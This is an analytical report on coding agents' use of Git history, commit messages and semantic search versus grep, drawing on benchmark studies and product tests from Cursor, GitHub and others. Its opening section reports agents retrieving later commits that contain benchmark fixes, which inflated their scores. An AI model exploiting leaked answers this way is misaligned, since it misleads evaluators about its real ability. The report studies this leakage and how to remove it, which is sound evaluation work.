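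Access to later commits can raise scores substantially. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the repository copies for SWE-bench Multilingual still contained the fixes for projects in languages other than Python. After the researchers removed later commits, none of eight models scored higher on the 300 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 fell by 8.0 points, or 24 tasks, and Kimi 2.6 fell by 5.0 points.

Jain's audit for Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. Blocking both later Git history and most internet access lowered its score from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Because the audit blocked both at once, it doesn't show how much of the drop came from blocking Git history. Opus's drop was also much smaller than the share of fixes it had retrieved, which suggests that it could have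 solved many of those tasks without looking up the fix.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) explains that even after an old version of a project is checked out, later commits can remain in other branches, in tags, and in Git's log of past positions. Its cleaned copies remove these and keep a single branch that ends just before the fix. The bluemonday study replaces the whole history with one commit. This is safer, but it also deletes the old commits that an agent could legitimately use, so a benchmark built this way can't measure the value of history.

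Systems that build a separate store of past changes have to filter that store too. RepoMem includes only commits from before the issue, and removes any issue whose text overlaps with the one it is testing, along with the linked commits. Chronos excludes pull requests opened or merged after the task's own pull request began, and applies the same rule when it follows links. SWE-Exp excludes later attempts only if they come from the same repository, so it can still use lessons from later issues in other projects.

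Filtering the store doesn't clean the copy of the repository where the agent runs commands, so a study needs to clean that copy too. Neither step removes fixes that the model remembers from training.

### Wrong and outdated explanations

In *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) show how a commit message can help or mislead an agent repairing a bug. They collected 453 agent-written patches that made previously passing tests fail. A model split each patch into small commits with messages, and a program ran the failing tests at different points in the commit sequence to find the commit that had probably caused the failure. Other agents then tried to repair the code with or without this information.

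It improved the success rate of four of the six models. Qwen3-Coder-Next's rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% and Nemotron's from 30.8% to 36.0%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's stayed at 61.3%, and GPT-6-Luna repaired 73 of 150 patches, down from 75. Some of the gain may come from knowing which commit to suspect, even without its message. Five of the six models also broke other tests more often.

In one case, a new call to `consume()` erased part of an XML document before the program read it. Without the history, Qwen deleted the call, which fixed the failing test but broke three others. With the history, Qwen read in the commit message why the call was there and moved it after the reading step.

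In another case, the commit message was wrong. An agent had deleted necessary line breaks, and the message called them "redundant". Qwen found the deletion and repeatedly proposed restoring the line breaks, but it kept returning to the message and raising the possibility that the tests were wrong. It ran out of steps without changing anything.

A message can also start out accurate and become false later. The shop might have an older commit that says "use local time for coupon expiry, since staff enter local dates". BM25 ranks messages by their words and not by date, so a search about coupon expiry could return this one above the UTC commit. Checking the message against `clock.py` would not reveal the problem, because `now` still returns local time. The agent would have to notice that the later UTC commit had changed the dates. This is easier if the search tool shows when each commit was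 made or, like Chronos, links a change to later work on the same files.

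## Evidence from products in use

In a benchmark, a coding agent may find an earlier fix in the commit history or the model's memory, but no such fix exists when a programmer asks for something new. Companies that sell coding agents handle such requests all the time and can use them to compare two versions of a product. They have published few results, with little detail, and most concern semantic search.

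### Cursor's tests of semantic search

In November 2025 Cursor announced that semantic search gave its agent "12.5% higher accuracy". The figure is for answering questions about code, not writing it. According to ZenML's *Enhancing AI Coding Agent Performance with Custom Semantic Search* (2025), Cursor tested each model on a private benchmark of retrieval questions with known answers, first with grep and other traditional tools, then with semantic search as well.

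Accuracy rose for every model, but by very different amounts, according to turbopuffer, which supplied the database for Cursor's index:

| Model | Relative gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Composer | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.7% |
| Grok Code | 11.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.7% |
| GPT-5 | 6.5% |

Cursor trained its own model, Composer, with semantic search among its tools, so Composer's figure may overstate the benefit. The other four models gained 10.5% on average.

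These are relative gains, and Cursor didn't publish the scores behind them. A 12.5% gain could mean a rise from 40% to 45% or from 80% to 90%.

The second test was an A/B test, in which a company gives two groups of its users different versions of a product, normally assigning them at random. Both groups used the same model, but only one group's agent had semantic search. Cursor measured how much of the agent's code stayed in the codebase and how often users sent a dissatisfied follow-up, such as a request to correct the work.

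| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Code retained, all codebases | 0.3% higher with semantic search |
| Code retained, codebases of at least 1,000 files | 2.6% higher with semantic search |
| Dissatisfied follow-ups | 2.2% higher without semantic search |

turbopuffer describes the last result as a 2.2% decrease with semantic search. That reverses the baseline but hardly changes the number. If users with semantic search sent 1,000 dissatisfied follow-ups, an equal group without it would send 1,022, and going from 1,022 to 1,000 is a drop of 2.15%. The missing base rate matters more. If one request in ten led to a dissatisfied follow-up, removing the tool would add about one more for every 450 requests.

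### Why the average effect is small

Cursor's explanation for the small differences is that the test covered every request to the agent, including those that needed no search. A request to rename a variable in an open file goes the same way in both groups. The average is therefore

average effect = share of requests affected × effect on those requests

If semantic search affected 5% of requests and raised retention by 6% on those, the average increase across all requests would be 0.3%. A 0.3% increase on every request would produce the same average, and Cursor hasn't published how often the agent used the tool.

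Dilution also makes an effect harder to detect. If a change affects only one request in ten, the average effect is a tenth as large, and detecting it takes roughly a hundred times as many requests. A company with many users can run such a test, but ZenML points out that Cursor gave no sample size, duration or significance level.

The 0.3% overall gain in retention and the 2.6% gain in large codebases are also consistent only under certain conditions. If semantic search had no effect in smaller codebases, large ones must have produced about 12% of the code (0.3 / 2.6). If large ones produced 25%, retention in the smaller ones must have fallen by about 0.5%. Both calculations assume that the overall figure is an average weighted by the amount of code. Either case is possible, and so is a chance error in one of the figures.

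Retention is also an imperfect sign of correct code. An agent that fixes the coupon bug in `is_active` instead of `clock.py` stops the complaints, so its code could stay in the shop's codebase for years and count as a success. The follow-up measure has the same problem, because users can complain only about mistakes they notice.

### Cursor drops the tool

As late as May 2026, Cursor's documentation cited the 12.5% result as a reason to combine semantic search with grep. Users then began to report that semantic search was gone, and one wrote in *Semantic search isn't being used / isn't in agent toolset?* that it had disappeared on 2 July. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the documentation, shows that Cursor had removed semantic search from its list of agent capabilities by 8 July.

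Cursor first replied on its forum that the behavior was expected and that the index still helped with retrieval. When a user, Alphayellowcat, later asked about the change in *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, an employee wrote that models had become so good at using grep that semantic search was "no longer helping in a meaningful way". Cursor has stopped computing embeddings of users' code, and its agent now uses ordinary file reads and Instant Grep, the company's indexed version of grep.

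One user objected that searches for a concept would get worse, such as asking where the code handles "DTC ship updates" without knowing that the class is called `ShippedProcessor`. An agent can guess search terms, but guessing takes extra turns and fails more often when names are inconsistent. Cursor's staff answered that, in their testing, current models handle such questions well because the agent tries several terms at once and then reads files to narrow the results. A case-insensitive search for "ship" would find this class, but in an online store's code it would also return many other matches.

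The staff gave no figures from that testing. In August, another user couldn't find a release note announcing the change and asked for it in *Codebase Indexing not working in v 3.12 onwards*.

Cursor had promoted semantic search and trained its own embedding model, so its decision to drop the tool is fairly strong evidence that the benefit had shrunk, though not that it had reached zero. An index of every customer's code is expensive to run, and turbopuffer reported that Cursor's held more than a trillion documents, so a small gain might not have justified the cost. The 2025 gains were largest in codebases with 1,000 files or more, and Cursor has released no newer results for codebases of that size.

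Newer models are also good with grep partly because the companies that train them chose to make them so. An employee said in the earlier thread, *Semantic search isn't being used / isn't in agent toolset?*, that Cursor had tuned Composer 2.5 to search with grep and file reads. The original Composer was trained with semantic search and gained the most from it. A comparison of search tools therefore partly measures which tool the model was trained to use.

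### A 2% saving at GitHub

GitHub added semantic search to its Copilot coding agent in March 2026. *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* reports that in testing, the agent completed tasks in 2% less time "without any change in quality". That would save 12 seconds on a ten-minute task. GitHub doesn't say how many tasks it tested, which model it used or how it judged quality, so quality may have stayed the same, or the test may have been too small to detect a difference.

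GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, has published more about a prototype for the same agent. *Repo Mind* describes an index of code, documentation, issues and pull requests, with a graph that groups related material. The system raised the share of SWE-bench Pro tasks the agent resolved from 44.97% to 46.09%. The gain had been larger earlier in the project, when Copilot used weaker models. As the models improved, they got better at finding context without help, which is also Cursor's reason for dropping its index.

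The share of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts rose by 6.7 percentage points, more than its average success rate did. The two measures can move separately. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task averages 50%, but it solves a given task three times in a row only 12.5% of the time. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% on both measures. The second agent may be more useful at work, because the same request reliably gets the same result. GitHub Next gives no margin of error for either gain.

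Repo Mind also shows how a gain can be diluted. Its tools included lookups like those of a language server, which the agent chose to use on only about 8% of tasks. It resolved 59.2% of those tasks, compared with 53.1% without Repo Mind, but this 6.1-point gain adds only about half a point to the overall rate. The percentages would fit a group of 49 tasks, in which case the gain is three tasks. Putting the lookups in a sub-agent added overhead without improving performance.

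### Anthropic's and Augment's accounts

The best-known argument for grep comes from Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer who works on Claude Code. Replying to a question about embeddings, Cherny wrote that early versions of Claude Code used a vector database on the user's computer, but that agentic search worked better. Rogut's *RAG is dead, right??* (2026) shows the reply, and Huxiu's *Anthropic的Claude Code放弃RAG，采用50年前的grep技术实现更优代码搜索* (2026) dates it to May 2025.

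Cherny gave no figures and didn't say which embedding model the team had used or what "better" meant. The team may have compared a single vector search with an agent that could search repeatedly, in which case the repetition could explain the result. An agent can also repeat semantic searches, as Cursor's did.

People have since overstated the case. Huxiu cites Sen and colleagues' study of chat history as support, but wrongly describes the questions in it as being about code.

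Augment, another company that sells a coding agent, had a similar experience. Colin Flaherty, a former engineer there, worked on an agent that reached the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The team tried adding embedding-based search but found that grep and find, a command that locates files by name, were enough. According to jxnl.co's *Why Grep Beat Embeddings in Our SWE-Bench Agent (Lessons from Augment)*, the agent made up for its simple tools by trying new searches until one worked.

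Despite that title, Flaherty said only that search wasn't what limited the agent's score. Flaherty's explanation is that SWE-bench repositories are small by commercial standards, their code is full of distinctive names, and a good engineer could solve about 90% of the tasks in under an hour. Flaherty still expects embeddings to help with very large codebases, with outside code that models haven't memorised, and with loosely written text such as chat messages. Flaherty advises companies that already have a semantic index to keep it and let the agent call it as a tool.

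Rogut, who works for turbopuffer, argues that an index saves agents from repeating one another's work. In an example from Rogut's talk, an agent uses 6,314 tokens to find out how a codebase filters metadata, while a search of a prepared index returns the relevant chunks in 424. At GPT-6 Astra's ordinary input price, the difference is about 6 cents. If a hundred programmers' agents need the same information, the savings come to $6, minus the cost of building the index and keeping it current. But this comparison is an example, not a measurement, and turbopuffer earns money when companies store embeddings.

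### What agents do in recorded sessions

In *How We Improved Agentic Search*, Entire, the company that tested its own tool on questions about commit history, classes 48.8% of agents' tool calls as related to search. The data cover 1,983 recorded sessions in which agents worked on the company's open-source command-line program. The agents made 202,142 tool calls, or about 102 per session.

File reads make up almost half of the 48.8%. Agents read files to find something, but also to prepare or check an edit, so the figure probably overstates how much they searched. Without file reads, the share drops to 25%. All the sessions come from one project, and agents might search more in a larger or less familiar codebase.

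Entire then took 60 tasks from these sessions and gave a Claude Sonnet agent different search tools. Replacing ripgrep, the ordinary tool, with fff cut the median search time from 14.7 milliseconds to 1.7. The average run became 4% shorter, from 38.57 seconds to 36.99, but faster searches can explain only about a twentieth of that reduction. With ripgrep, the agent had spent only 0.14 seconds per run waiting for tools of any kind, and most of the remaining time went to the model.

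The saving disappeared in a second comparison on the same 60 tasks, where ripgrep averaged 34.98 seconds and fff averaged 34.97. Ripgrep's own average fell by 9% between the two experiments. If apparently identical setups can differ that much, a company would need far more than 60 runs to establish a 2% saving like GitHub's.

These results don't carry over to very large repositories, where a single grep can take many seconds and a faster search could save noticeable time.

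Entire also built a tool, pgr, which lists definitions first and puts source files ahead of tests. In the second comparison, the agent cost 8% less and finished 4% sooner with pgr than with ripgrep, but made slightly more tool calls. To test the ranking alone, Entire replayed the first search from each of 50 runs. The top result was relevant 34% of the time with pgr and 26% with ripgrep, a difference that could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from −4.7 to +20.7 points). A file counted as relevant if the agent in the original run had opened it after searching with ripgrep, which probably favoured ripgrep.

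None of these tests checked whether the agent's answers or code were correct. Entire has a commercial interest, since it began selling a search product in September 2026, as Drenova announced. Even so, Entire says its data don't show that better search reliably reduces tool calls or cost.

### Products that still add semantic search

Other companies were adding semantic search around the time Cursor dropped it. Snowflake's *Cortex Code Desktop v1.18.0 release notes* announce a tool that lets the company's coding agent search by meaning, keyword or both. JetBrains described its own semantic search system for agents in September 2026.

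Their customers' codebases may be larger or use less consistent names than the typical Cursor user's, but commercial interests could also be a factor. Snowflake's tool runs on the company's own embedding service. Anthropic, which prefers agentic search, charges many customers for the tokens that repeated searching uses.

Cursor also reduced users' token costs by 7% by changing other parts of the harness, without lowering the agent's quality, according to Yee's *Improved token efficiency for longer agent runs* (2026). The changes included shortening the system prompt, loading tools only when the agent needs them, reusing cached tokens better and compressing file reads.
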